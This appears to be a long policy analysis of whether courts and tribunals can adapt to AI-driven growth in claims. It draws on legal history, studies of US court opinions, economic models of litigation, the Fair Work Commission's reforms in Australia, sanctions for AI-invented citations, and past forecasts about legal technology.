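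Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They criticise people who treat existing arrangements as fixed, and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance to useful change. Their view is therefore closer to saying that institutions can hold if somebody reforms them than to saying that nothing will break.

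The weak point of this argument in law is that litigants and institutions adopt AI at different speeds. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, cites a survey in which 40% of lawyers across 27 countries worked in offices that used AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Self-represented people in Santa Clara County have adopted it much faster. A court receives their complaints whether or not it uses AI, and even if the bottlenecks in legal services described earlier keep litigants from getting better results.

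### How long the motor car took

The motor car is a useful parallel because it injured many people and the existing law didn't suit it. In the 19th century, a person hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue only the seller who had a contract with them. An English court held in 1842 that an injured coach driver couldn't sue the contractor responsible for maintaining the coach, because the contractor had made no promise to him. In 1852 New York's highest court made an exception for a mislabelled poison. *MacPherson v. Buick* later changed the rule, and Goldberg and Zipursky, two law professors, cite both earlier cases in their centenary article on it.

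In 1911 a wheel failed on Donald MacPherson's new Buick and put him in hospital. He had bought the car from a dealer, so Buick argued that it had never sold him anything. Time's *torts a big stick for consumers* calls this a plausible defence for its day. New York's highest court rejected it in 1916, when Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended the reasoning of the poison case to any product that is dangerous when badly made and that the maker knows people other than the direct buyer will use.

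| Date | Change in US law |
|---|---|
| 1916 | New York lets an injured driver sue the car's maker |
| 1927 | Massachusetts brings in the first compulsory car insurance |
| Early 1930s | Academics propose compensating victims without a lawsuit |
| 1946 | Massachusetts's highest court adopts New York's 1916 rule |
| 1960s | State courts begin to hold makers liable for defects without proof of carelessness |
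| 1970 | Massachusetts passes the first no-fault car insurance law |

Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, describes the system of liability and insurance as an extension of old legal principles to a new machine, the car. That supports the adaptation view. But according to its *History of the No-Fault Concept*, the academics who proposed a different system wanted faster and fuller payment than lawsuits provided, and legislatures took about 40 years to act on their proposal.

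The leading ruling came five years after the accident, and the whole sequence took nearly 60 years. If AI law moved at the same pace from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the leading ruling would come in late 2027 and the last of these changes around 2080. Americans didn't wait for the law before buying cars. They had about half a million motor vehicles in 1910 and more than 26 million in 1930, when about 30,000 people died on the roads. A pedestrian injured in 1920 by a driver with no money or insurance could win in court and still collect nothing. The law eventually adapted, but it may have failed many of these victims in the meantime.

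The parallel with cars also leaves out that AI makes lawsuits easier to write. Cars created new disputes, but the effort of filing still limited how many reached the courts.

### What federal judges do with AI disputes

*Visible to the Court* provides some evidence on how US judges are handling the change. Researchers at the University of Washington searched a government database for federal court opinions that mentioned AI in their first ten pages. They found 727, removed 168 in which AI wasn't central, and developed categories by hand for the remaining 559, which date from 2006 to April 2026. GPT-5 sorted most of the opinions, and its labels agreed closely with human ones in a random check of 50.

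| Subject | Opinions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | A party files papers written with AI |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | Authors sue over training data |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | A company exaggerates what its AI can do |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | An app scans faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | A railway relies on automated track checks |
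| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | Hiring software allegedly disfavours people over 40 |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | A platform allegedly uses AI to entrench a monopoly |

The study also gives a 27% share for AI in legal proceedings, but the table with that figure uses a total of 469 opinions and doesn't match the count of 217.

Judges mostly decided these cases under existing laws. When automated calls to voters used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice, for example, the plaintiffs sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The researchers call this "piecemeal" governance because rules emerge one case at a time and only where an older law fits.

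To see which harms the courts were missing, the researchers compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up about 15% of the incidents, but only about 4% of the opinions concerned justice and equity. Another 26% of the incidents involved unsafe or failing AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. Intellectual property accounted for a quarter of the opinions but almost none of the incidents.

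Some of the gap comes from rules that end a case before a judge considers the harm. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to the attackers. A federal appeals court held that the claims were barred by a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for their users' content, so the court never decided whether the algorithm had caused harm. Discrimination claims can fail because some laws require proof of intent, which is hard to show when an opaque system made the decision. Contracts that require private arbitration keep other disputes out of court.

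The comparison with the database is rough, because the database depends on what people notice and report, and many of its incidents could have ended in a refund, a settlement or a state court case. The gap shows where to look for unresolved harm but doesn't measure it.

The finding about existing doctrine is weaker evidence for adaptation than it appears, because judges have to apply existing law until a legislature changes it, whether or not that law works. The study counts both a dismissal under an old statute and a sensible extension of an old rule as existing doctrine. It also can't detect bypass, because when someone takes a chatbot's advice and never sues, no court writes an opinion.

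### Cheaper contracts and cheaper lawsuits

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, gives a reason the law might adapt to AI faster than it did to the car. AI can reduce disputes by making it cheaper to write detailed contracts that specify who pays if something goes wrong. But it also makes lawsuits cheaper, which gives people less reason to write careful contracts or to settle.

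Suppose a man buys a used van, it breaks down, and he claims $20,000 from the seller. He thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, while the seller thinks he has only a 30% chance. A trial would cost each of them $6,000. He expects a trial to bring him $8,000 after costs ($14,000 − $6,000), and the seller expects to lose $12,000 ($6,000 + $6,000), so both would prefer to settle for any amount in between. If AI halves the cost of a trial, he will accept no less than $11,000 and the seller will pay no more than $9,000, so they go to court.

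In this model, people settle only when their combined trial costs at least equal the difference between the awards they expect, which is $8,000 here. If a reliable prediction tool brought their estimates to 60% and 40%, the difference would fall to $4,000 and they could settle again even at the lower trial costs. A chatbot that told each of them what they wanted to hear would push their estimates further apart.

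More trials would give judges more chances to change the law. Thompson draws on an older theory that people challenge wasteful legal rules more often than good ones, because wasteful rules cost them more. If lawsuits were cheaper, courts would then replace bad rules faster. The effect should be clearest in tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs between people who usually have no contract. Thompson suggests that tort law might adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less.

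The main threat to this process, which Thompson also identifies, is that courts that fear being overwhelmed may raise fees or make it harder to qualify to sue, which would screen out some of the cases that could have improved the law. Faster adaptation therefore depends on courts having the capacity to hear the extra cases. It also depends on cases ending in rulings, and several of the most important AI disputes so far have ended in settlements.

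An earlier version of the theory, in Thompson's *AI and the law* (2024), makes testable predictions. Thompson expects more tort litigation. Among areas governed by contracts, he expects less litigation in commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where gaps in a contract can be expensive, and more in commodity trading, mass consumer goods and markets where most participants are retired. The rise in state court cases in 2023 came from contract disputes, which goes against the tort prediction, but few people were using AI to sue by then, so figures for 2025 and 2026 would be a fairer test. Thompson says the net effect on contract and property law as a whole is uncertain, so no overall result there could count against the theory.

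### What would count against adaptation

The claim that nothing important will break is easy to test in principle. It would be false if even one major tribunal stopped doing its job for most of its users for several years, despite reforms. The milder claim that law eventually adapts is testable only if it comes with a deadline. Without one, a supporter could call even a ten-year backlog an early stage of adaptation and cite the history of the motor car as support.

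Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they also describe their essay as stating a worldview, and they give no probabilities. Their timescale is the easiest part to refute. It would look wrong if, within a few years, AI changed who wins ordinary legal disputes and how most people resolve them. Fast adoption alone wouldn't be enough, because they could reply that outcomes for self-represented people in federal courts have barely changed.

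Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reform, but that claim fits any outcome unless someone names the reform beforehand. Otherwise, one could attribute courts' success to sufficient reform or their failure to reform that came too late. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* include a forecast about work that is even harder to test: "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

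### How institutions might decay together

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, take almost the opposite position. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the free press.

They use "institution" in a sociological sense, to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or law. A court or hospital is an organisation that puts those norms into practice. A court could therefore clear its cases on time while the institution of law decayed, because judges no longer exercised judgement or the public no longer accepted their decisions. In their account, institutions need a purpose, a hierarchy in which particular people answer for decisions, expertise passed from one generation to the next, enough independence to correct mistakes,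 and people who believe in them.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages these features because of its "affordances", the uses that a tool's design encourages. A mug's design encourages people to lift it, and AI's design encourages people to let it think for them. They say the damage takes three forms.

**Expertise.** When an AI system gives good answers, staff stop practising the skill and stop teaching it to newcomers. If its answers are bad, someone has to find and fix the mistakes, or they spread to other institutions. A court clerk who has relied on AI summaries for five years might no longer notice when one leaves out the main argument. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. This is suggestive, but the survey measured self-reported effort, not loss of skill. Hartzog and Silbey also claim that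 AI rarely produces original ideas, which already looks out of date, but the argument about skills doesn't depend on it.

**Decision-making.** A person who follows a rule can question it, make an exception or refuse. When software applies the rule, its developers have already made some of the moral choices, and the people affected may never learn what they were. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 because a government AI system found unpaid tax. Nobody can explain the figure, but officials assume the system is free of bias and error. Such a decision is hard to challenge, and nobody can tell whether the system would treat a similar taxpayer the same way.

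This is probably their strongest argument about law, but it applies to some human decisions too. They list juries among the safeguards of the rule of law, although an American jury gives no reasons for its verdict. Juries are acceptable because they operate within a long-established procedure, with a judge, opposing lawyers and an appeal. A legislature could require similar safeguards for AI-assisted decisions, including a named official who must explain each decision.

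People learn to handle disagreement by working with one another, and they lose practice when they consult a system that flatters them. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who had received workslop from a colleague, 42% thought the colleague less trustworthy afterwards. The study was about offices, so it is indirect evidence about courts. The argument would apply most directly where the law depends on people talking to each other, as in jury deliberations and settlement conferences.

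Hartzog and Silbey expect every institution to decline because the same tools and the same incentives to save time are present in all of them. Universities also train lawyers and judges, so a loss of expertise in one institution could spread to another. Hartzog and Silbey don't compare courts with copyright or licensing.

### "Relative to what?"

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In its abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he objects that they compare institutions that use AI with universities, courts and newspapers as these ought to work. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman wants them to consider where AI might improve a weak institution.

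The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In a hypothetical group of 100 tenants facing eviction, 10 have lawyers and win 50% of the time, while 90 go alone and win 20% of the time, for a total of 23 wins. If everyone without a lawyer uses a chatbot that raises their chance to 25%, and 5 of the 10 with lawyers switch to it as well, the tenants win about 26 cases. That is more than before but far fewer than the 50 they would win if everyone had a lawyer. If the chatbot didn't improve anyone's chances, they would win only 21 or 22, because 5 tenants gave up their lawyers.

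Perlman's objection is convincing about access to justice today. It is less convincing against the argument that expertise will gradually be lost, because chatbots could help tenants this year while making it harder to train the housing lawyers of 2040.

The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell and notes that Perlman disclosed using Claude to help draft the response. Horwitz thinks the question of comparison is somewhat beside the point, because the paper's value lies in treating institutions as social processes instead of machines that produce results. But he points out that trust in institutions and respect for their rules were falling well before generative AI, which he compares to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

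Even sympathetic readers have narrowed the claim. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but wants the word "Generative" in its title, since the argument is about current systems, not all possible AI. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss the contrast between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, as well as the case for tools designed for particular institutions. If such tools could work safely, the harm would depend on design and use, and decline wouldn't be inevitable.

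### What would count against decay

Hartzog and Silbey write that using AI gives an institution a "half-life", but they don't say how long it is, so their prediction that the institution will fail can't turn out to be wrong. Their argument about expertise has a similar problem. They say AI undermines an institution whether the AI is right or wrong, so no measurement of its accuracy could count against the argument.

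They do make one testable claim, that institutions become less durable and adaptable the more they use AI. A court system could introduce an AI summarising tool in a randomly chosen half of its courthouses and give it to the rest two years later. Just before the second group received it, clerks in both groups would check the same summaries, some with planted errors, without using AI. If the clerks who had used the tool for two years found as many errors as the others, that would count against the claim about expertise. Researchers could also compare how often appeal courts overturned each group's decisions, and whether losing parties thought the explanation they received was fair.

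Surveys showing that public trust in courts falls each year would not be enough to support the paper, because Horwitz's explanation predicts the same trend. Supporters would need to show that trust fell faster where courts relied more on AI. The idea that institutions decay together would be less plausible if one, such as a tribunal flooded with claims, failed while other legal institutions that used AI heavily stayed healthy for years.

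## Can courts and rule-makers adapt in time?

People who expect courts to run out of capacity and people who expect the law to adapt mostly agree that AI is bringing courts more work, but they disagree about whether institutions can change as fast as their caseloads grow. The most detailed evidence so far comes from Australia's Fair Work Commission, whose managers have published figures on its rising caseload and described each attempt to cope with it.

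### The rise in claims at the Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission used to receive 30,000 to 31,000 applications in a normal year. It received 40,190 in 2023–24, according to Doraisamy (2024), in *FWC saw 27% increase in lodgements in FY23–24*, and 44,075 in 2024–25. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the president, Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 for 2025–26. In the Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026), general manager Murray Furlong put the count at 44,039 by the end of April, ten months into the financial year. At that rate, the full year would come to about 52,800.

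Much of the growth is in two kinds of claim by dismissed workers. In an unfair dismissal claim, the worker argues that the dismissal was harsh or unreasonable, and the Commission can decide the case. In a general protections claim, the worker alleges that the employer acted for a prohibited reason, such as discrimination or union activity. The Commission can try to settle these claims but can decide them only if both sides agree, and a worker who doesn't settle can go to court. General protections claims over dismissals rose 31% in six months, from 1,790 in the Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Apr–Jun 2025* to 2,351 in its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*.

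At first the Commission kept up. In 2023–24 it finalised 39,196 matters, nearly as many as it received, and 82% of them within eight weeks. By February 2026, however, Hatcher was warning that the surge in AI-driven claims was compromising the Commission's ability to deal with major cases, such as those on working from home and gig workers' rights (Hannan, *FWC President Issues AI Warning*).

### How much of the rise AI explains

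Hatcher first suspected that the rise in claims came from a labour market still unsettled after the pandemic, but it went on too long for that to explain it. The Commission then noticed that the rise had begun soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In research that the Commission paid for, about 40% of the applicants surveyed said they had used generative AI, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). The Commission's members thought the true share in the six months to March 2026 was between 50% and 75%.

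The researchers concluded that AI encourages claims by making it easier to apply and giving people more confidence in their chances. Chatbots also direct people to general protections when they can't claim unfair dismissal, for instance because they worked for less than six months. That would help explain why general protections claims have grown faster.

The survey also limits how much of the growth AI can explain. The Commission expected its workload to grow by a little over 70% in three years, so about 41 of every 100 matters it now receives are extra. If only 40 of those 100 applicants used AI, it could explain the whole rise only if hardly any of the 40 would have applied without it. That is implausible, since many would surely have filled in the form themselves. But if 60 used AI and half of them would not have applied without it, AI would account for 30 of the 41 extra matters, or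 nearly three-quarters. The comparison is rough because the survey covered dismissal claims and the 70% covers all matters. Still, it suggests that AI could well be the main cause, but not the only one.

Amanda Rishworth (2026), the workplace relations minister, blames AI and also paid agents, who charge dismissed workers to run their claims. Some of these agents presumably use AI too. The Commission describes a ten-year shift from collective disputes to individual claims, which began long before ChatGPT.

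Budget cuts slow the Commission down, though they don't create claims. Its funding was about A$111 million in 2024–25 and fell by about A$2 million the next year, with another cut to follow. Hatcher expects costs to exceed funding by about A$15 million in 2027–28.

Other countries offer a partial check, because Australian budgets and court rulings don't affect them. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports that British employment tribunals had a record 70,000 single claims open at the end of June 2026. New claims were up 28% on a year earlier, which is consistent with a cause that both countries share. But British judges describe the evidence that AI makes claims more complex as anecdotal, according to *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026). The tribunals also closed 6% fewer claims than a year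 earlier, so their backlog would have been under pressure even without the extra claims.

### What the Commission has changed

In July 2025 Hatcher set up a working group on general protections claims, and in November he announced the group's reforms. New forms call for fuller explanations from both sides, though Hatcher admitted a cynic would expect AI to handle the new questions. Parties can no longer spend settlement conferences arguing about who is right. The person running the conference asks what each side wants and ends it if either doesn't want to settle.

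In May 2026 Furlong described further trials, including the early contact with parties described above. A separate review of unfair dismissal was planned for the second half of the year. The Commission was also moving dismissal claims to an online portal, which already received 73% of them.

Parliament then changed the law. Since a 2020 Federal Court ruling, if an employer disputed that it had dismissed a worker, the Commission had needed to hold a hearing on that question before trying to settle a general protections claim. This requirement produced the 1,400 extra matters in Furlong's figures. A bill introduced on 3 June removed it. Shannon and Rothfield (2026), in *Drowning in dismissal claims*, list three other changes: staff conciliators can be given power to issue the certificate that lets a worker go to court, members can decide unfair dismissal cases on paper if both sides agree,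 and the Commission can restrict repeat filers. Parliament passed the bill on 30 June, according to Ai Group's *Amendments to the Fair Work Act* (2026), and it took effect the following week.

It is too early to say whether these changes work. Furlong reported that early contact had finalised many cases quickly, but gave no figures. The Commission was still assessing its own pilots. The new forms and conferences haven't visibly reduced demand. In January 2026 the Commission received 609 general protections claims over dismissals, 78% more than in January 2025, according to papers released by DEWR, the federal employment department. Procedural changes might not reduce demand, since most of them apply only after someone has filed.

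Faster conferences could encourage more claims. In HRD's *Surging Fair Work claims leave employers at a disadvantage*, Graeme Watson, a former vice president of the Commission, and the lawyer Kirsty Faichen argue that the surge puts employers under pressure to settle whatever the merits. An employer who would spend A$10,000 fighting a hopeless claim has good reason to pay A$3,000 to end it. If workers and paid agents learn this, more of them will file weak claims. Hatcher responds that the Commission has no power to judge these cases and that anyone who wants a ruling can go to court.

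That answer may move some of the load elsewhere. The Federal Court of Australia assigned its judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court doesn't link the increase to AI, and nobody has shown that the extra cases came from the Commission.

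### Making people disclose their use of AI

Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Commission has had to say so and explain how. A person must check the document, including that every case it cites exists, without using another AI tool. A witness statement must be in the witness's own words. If someone breaks the rules, the Commission may disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case. Four Australian courts issued their own AI rules between April and June.

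A court can easily require people to disclose AI use, but enforcing the rule is hard. Only 40% of applicants admitted using AI, while members suspected that 50–75% had, which suggests that some people will not disclose it. The rule also comes too late to affect the decision to make a claim, where the Commission's research found that AI matters most. It may improve filings more than it reduces their number.

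Disclosure mainly burdens people who tell the truth. The Commission promises that disclosure won't change how it assesses a document, but a worker can't check whether a member reads an AI-assisted statement more sceptically. Professional representatives must also link to every case they cite, which makes invented cases easy to spot. Courts could require this of everyone, but people unused to legal databases would find it harder than lawyers do to check case law and link to it.

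### Fabricated citations and the penalties for them

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. The database held about 120 decisions in May 2025, about 500 in early November and more than 1,200 by the spring of 2026. Between November and the spring, it doubled about every four months. Some of the growth probably came from courts checking more often and people reporting more cases to Charlotin. But the database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

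Penalties grew heavier over the same years. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited six invented cases. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, there wouldn't be so many earlier examples. Two months later a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000. Penalties should deter lawyers more than they deter self-represented people, who have no licence to lose and often little money.

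Judges can instead order a self-represented person to pay some of the other side's costs. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes the case of Sadnan Khan, whom the supermarket Aldi dismissed three days before he reached the six months of employment required for an unfair dismissal claim. Commission staff pointed out the problem within two days of his application. The member hearing the case warned him twice by email, but he kept filing AI-drafted arguments based on the wrong date. In August 2026 the Commission ordered him to pay A$1,230.

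The order seems fair after so many warnings. But each side normally pays its own costs at the Commission so that people aren't afraid to represent themselves. Ashurst, a law firm, urges employers to seek costs orders as a deterrent. If such orders became routine, they would also deter workers with good but uncertain claims.

Courts and prosecutors have made the same mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented or inaccurate material. They later told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had been issued without the usual checks. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases. An appeal court set it aside in June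 2025. That autumn a district attorney in Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor had used AI for a filing with a false citation.

Errors by judges and prosecutors are much more serious than one in a tenant's complaint, because a judge's order takes effect at once and a prosecutor's filing can keep someone in jail. Opposing lawyers often find these errors, but people without lawyers are less likely to, so the errors caught so far are probably not a fair sample of all those made.

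### Limits on repeat filers, and fees

Under Australia's new law, the Commission can stop a person from making further claims of a specified kind without permission if it has dismissed one of that person's claims as frivolous, vexatious or hopeless. English courts can make similar "civil restraint orders", and US federal judges can bar persistent litigants from filing without leave. These orders place little burden on honest litigants, because a judge first looks at the person's record and must let them respond.

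They also do little about a surge. A worker rarely loses more than one job in a year, so most of the Commission's new claims presumably come from first-time claimants. An order would help against someone who used AI to send 60 filings, like the woman in the Nippon Life case, but not against a thousand people who each file once.

Fees can sharply reduce the number of claims, but they are a poor way to choose which ones to discourage. From 2013 Britain charged up to £1,200 to take an employment claim to a hearing, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they kept people from enforcing their rights, and noted that the share of successful claims hadn't risen.

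A fee can stop a strong claim and let a weak one through. Suppose the fee is A$900. A worker with an 80% chance of recovering A$1,000 in unpaid wages has a claim worth A$800 on average, so it isn't worth bringing. Another worker with a 5% chance of winning A$20,000 has a claim worth A$1,000 on average, and files. Refunding the fee to winners would work better, but a worker who has just lost a job may not have A$900 to pay upfront.

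### Triage, and courts' own use of AI

Triage means sorting cases early so that staff spend the most time where it matters. The Commission's website now has a quiz to help people check whether they are eligible before they apply. The researchers the Commission hired suggested that it consider stricter eligibility checks and its own AI tool.

Khan's case shows the limits of triage, because staff spotted the fatal date almost at once and the claim still took up a hearing. A stricter check might have refused Khan's claim, but it might also have turned away Baker, a casual academic at Macquarie University who used AI to help prepare his claim that he should count as a permanent part-time employee. He won in August 2026. A short form might not have captured the teaching pattern that decided his case.

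The Commission is building an AI assistant to check that workplace agreements are complete and lawful before staff review them. It is also considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* records that in October 2026 the Commission disclosed using AI agents for administrative tasks, and that it rules out generative AI for making decisions. None of these tools directly speeds up the handling of dismissal claims, which have grown most, though they may free staff to work on those claims.

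Brazil has gone much further. Its courts received about 39 million new cases in 2024 and ended the year with around 80 million pending. The Supreme Federal Court began work in 2018 on Victor, a system that sorts appeals by legal issue. In December 2024 it introduced MARIA, which drafts summaries and reports for staff to check. Under 2025 rules from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, judges may use generative AI but must review its output and remain responsible for the decision. The Council had investigated a federal judge in 2023 over a ruling that cited precedents invented by ChatGPT.

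The fall in Brazil's backlog in 2024 isn't good evidence that AI helps courts clear cases. The Council had told courts that year to close stalled tax collection cases worth less than 10,000 reais, which would have reduced the backlog without any software. New cases also kept arriving in large numbers, and Brazilian lawyers can use AI to write them. A court that uses AI to read more papers may only be keeping pace with parties who use it to write more. The risk for honest litigants is that an AI summary leaves out their best point and nobody tells them.

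### Comparing speeds

The time that each kind of response takes varies enormously.

| Change | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in Charlotin's database double | About 4 months | November 2025 to spring 2026 |
| General protections dismissal claims double | 15 to 42 months | Pace of late 2025, or three-year average |
| The Commission redesigns its handling of those claims | 4 months | July to November 2025 |
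| The Commission brings in its AI disclosure rule | 7 months | First draft to start date |
| Australia's Parliament changes the Commission's procedures | 5 weeks | Bill introduced to law in force |
| US judges adopt a deepfake evidence rule | At least 6 years | 2023 to December 2029 at the earliest |
| US Congress agrees to add many federal judges | 34 years | 1990 to 2024, when the president vetoed the bill |

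The three-year average comes from the Fair Work Commission's *FWC Bulletin* (2026), which projected growth of 80% by June 2026. The faster figure is based on only two quarters, and some of that rise may be seasonal.

An institution that can rewrite its own procedures can act within months, quickly enough to respond before claims double, but a court that needs a rules committee or a legislature usually can't. Parliament's five weeks understate its response time, because the ruling it was correcting was nearly six years old. Limited capacity therefore looks more dangerous for US federal courts than for the Commission, although the Commission's caseload has grown much faster.

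Most of the reforms give a single gain while the caseload keeps growing, so adopting them quickly isn't enough. Suppose the one-hour limit let staff hold twice as many conferences. At the rates in the table, growth in claims would use up that gain in 15 to 42 months. The Commission could shorten conferences only so many times, since a ten-minute conference would settle very little. It would then need more money, fewer claims or tools that save time on every case.

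The growth could also stop by itself. There are only so many dismissed workers in Australia, and once nearly all of them ask a chatbot what to do, AI can't bring in many more. Hatcher said in May that the Commission didn't yet know "what the new normal looks like". At a smaller tribunal, the NSW Industrial Relations Commission, finalised matters grew faster than new ones in 2025. They rose 36%, twice the growth in new matters, according to *The Commission's Annual Report 2025 now available*. But that tribunal is so small that a few extra members could make a large difference.

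### What data would settle the dispute

The Commission forecast a 3.5-month wait for a conference if it changed nothing. If the wait in March 2027 is well below that while claims are still rising, the reforms are probably working. If claims have levelled off, a short wait would be much weaker evidence of that.

The Commission changed its handling of general protections claims in November 2025 but planned to review unfair dismissal only in the second half of 2026. Researchers could therefore also test for adaptation by comparing how waiting times for the two types of claim changed after the first reforms. If waiting times for general protections claims improved relative to those for unfair dismissal, that would be evidence of adaptation, unless the Commission had simply moved staff from unfair dismissal to general protections.

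The annual reports for 2026–27 and 2027–28 will show whether the Commission finalises at least as many matters as it receives, and whether it meets its 8- and 16-week targets. If it falls short on both measures for two years despite the new law, that would be strong evidence for the capacity view. The new AI declarations on its forms should also show whether AI-assisted claims end differently from other claims, though only for people who admit to using AI.

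Figures from the courts that hear unsettled claims matter just as much. The Federal Circuit and Family Court finalised 87% of its general federal law filings within 12 months in 2025–26 (Carolino, 2026, *FCFCOA aims to highlight timely outcomes in its 2025–26 annual report*). If that share falls sharply while the Commission's waits get shorter, the Commission may have passed its backlog on to the court.

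Finding out whether honest claimants have given up is harder. The Commission's portal could help if it records people who start an application and never finish it. Researchers could interview a random sample of them and have employment lawyers assess their claims without being told why they stopped. Shorter waits would be poor evidence of adaptation if many of those people had good cases.

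## How past forecasts about AI and law have performed

The Fair Work Commission's forecast of its own caseload includes a number and a date, so the commission's annual reports will show whether it was right. Lawyers, economists and journalists have made forecasts about computers and the law since the 1990s, and many are now old enough to check. Most are hard to score because they lack a number, a date or both.

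### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be right about direction, timing and size, or about only some of them. If someone predicted in 2020 that AI would double a court's caseload by 2023, and the caseload had risen 30% by 2026, they were right about the direction but overestimated the size and speed of the increase.

A forecast that includes a probability can be scored more exactly with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

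The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. If eight of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each event an 80% chance averages 0.16. One who gave each a 100% chance averages a worse 0.20, because each of the two misses adds a full point to the total.

Hardly any of the well-known forecasts about AI and law included a probability, so readers usually have to judge them on direction, timing and size. Forecasts without a date can't be judged on timing, which protects the forecaster but makes them less useful to everyone else.

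### Richard Susskind's predictions since 1996

Richard Susskind, a British writer and adviser on legal technology, has the longest forecasting record. His 1996 book *The Future of Law* correctly predicted that lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by email and that lawyers would start their research on the web. In Legal Talk Network's *How Technology Will Change Justice* (2020), he recalled that the Law Society of England and Wales had responded to these predictions by saying he shouldn't be allowed to speak in public.

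The book's larger claim was that lawyers would spend less time advising clients one at a time and more time building fixed-price information services for many people. These services would reach a "latent legal market" of people who found lawyers too expensive or impractical. Widdison (1996), reviewing the book in *Future Perfect?*, described its horizon as 30 years or more, while Susskind later called it a 20-year prediction. The forecast's score therefore depends on whether the deadline is 2016 or 2026 or later.

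In *Towards 'Open Lawyering'* (2011), published by the Society for Computers and Law, technology lawyer Jeremy Newton checked 12 of the changes the book had predicted. By a rough count of his verdicts, five had at least partly come true. Three more described how lawyers worked by 2011, but he thought technology wasn't the reason or that they had already worked that way in 1996. Four had mostly not happened: business clients seldom looked up the law for themselves, hourly billing survived, most lawyers still gave traditional advice, and lawyers still used a lot of paper. Newton also predicted that clients would still want genuine legal experts in another 15 years, and they did when that period ended in February 2026.

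Susskind's shorter-term forecasts had mixed results. In 1998 he said that within 15 years the internet would be the natural first place to look for information on anything, and the Law Society Gazette notes that this happened well within his timescale. Nelson and Simek (2013), in *Back to the Future*, thought his early predictions held up well, but he had wrongly expected televisions and computers to merge widely in Britain within three to five years. According to mrlegal.ca's *The end of lawyers?*, he also conceded that online auctions for legal services hadn't caught on, but maintained that they eventually would.

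A more important omission was AI, which played only a small part in Richard Susskind's 2008 book *The End of Lawyers?*, as the Law Society Gazette points out. Although he had written his doctoral thesis on AI and law, the systems of the time had disappointed people. By 2016, AI was central to a lecture he gave on his old predictions, according to SCL's *Has the Future Arrived?* (2016).

In the 2020 interview, Susskind said he had the direction right but was "probably five years out", meaning that events came later than he had predicted. This is a fair description of much of his record but too generous to his forecasts about billing. Some of his forecasts are still open, including one from *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), quoted in *Living Through a Paradigm Shift*, that legal institutions and lawyers would change more radically in two decades than they had in two centuries. That will be hard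 to judge even in 2033, because nobody has measured how much they changed between 1813 and 2013.

### Paralegals, lawyers and judges

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to relate those labels to nine measures of what each job requires, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity. They expected that high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

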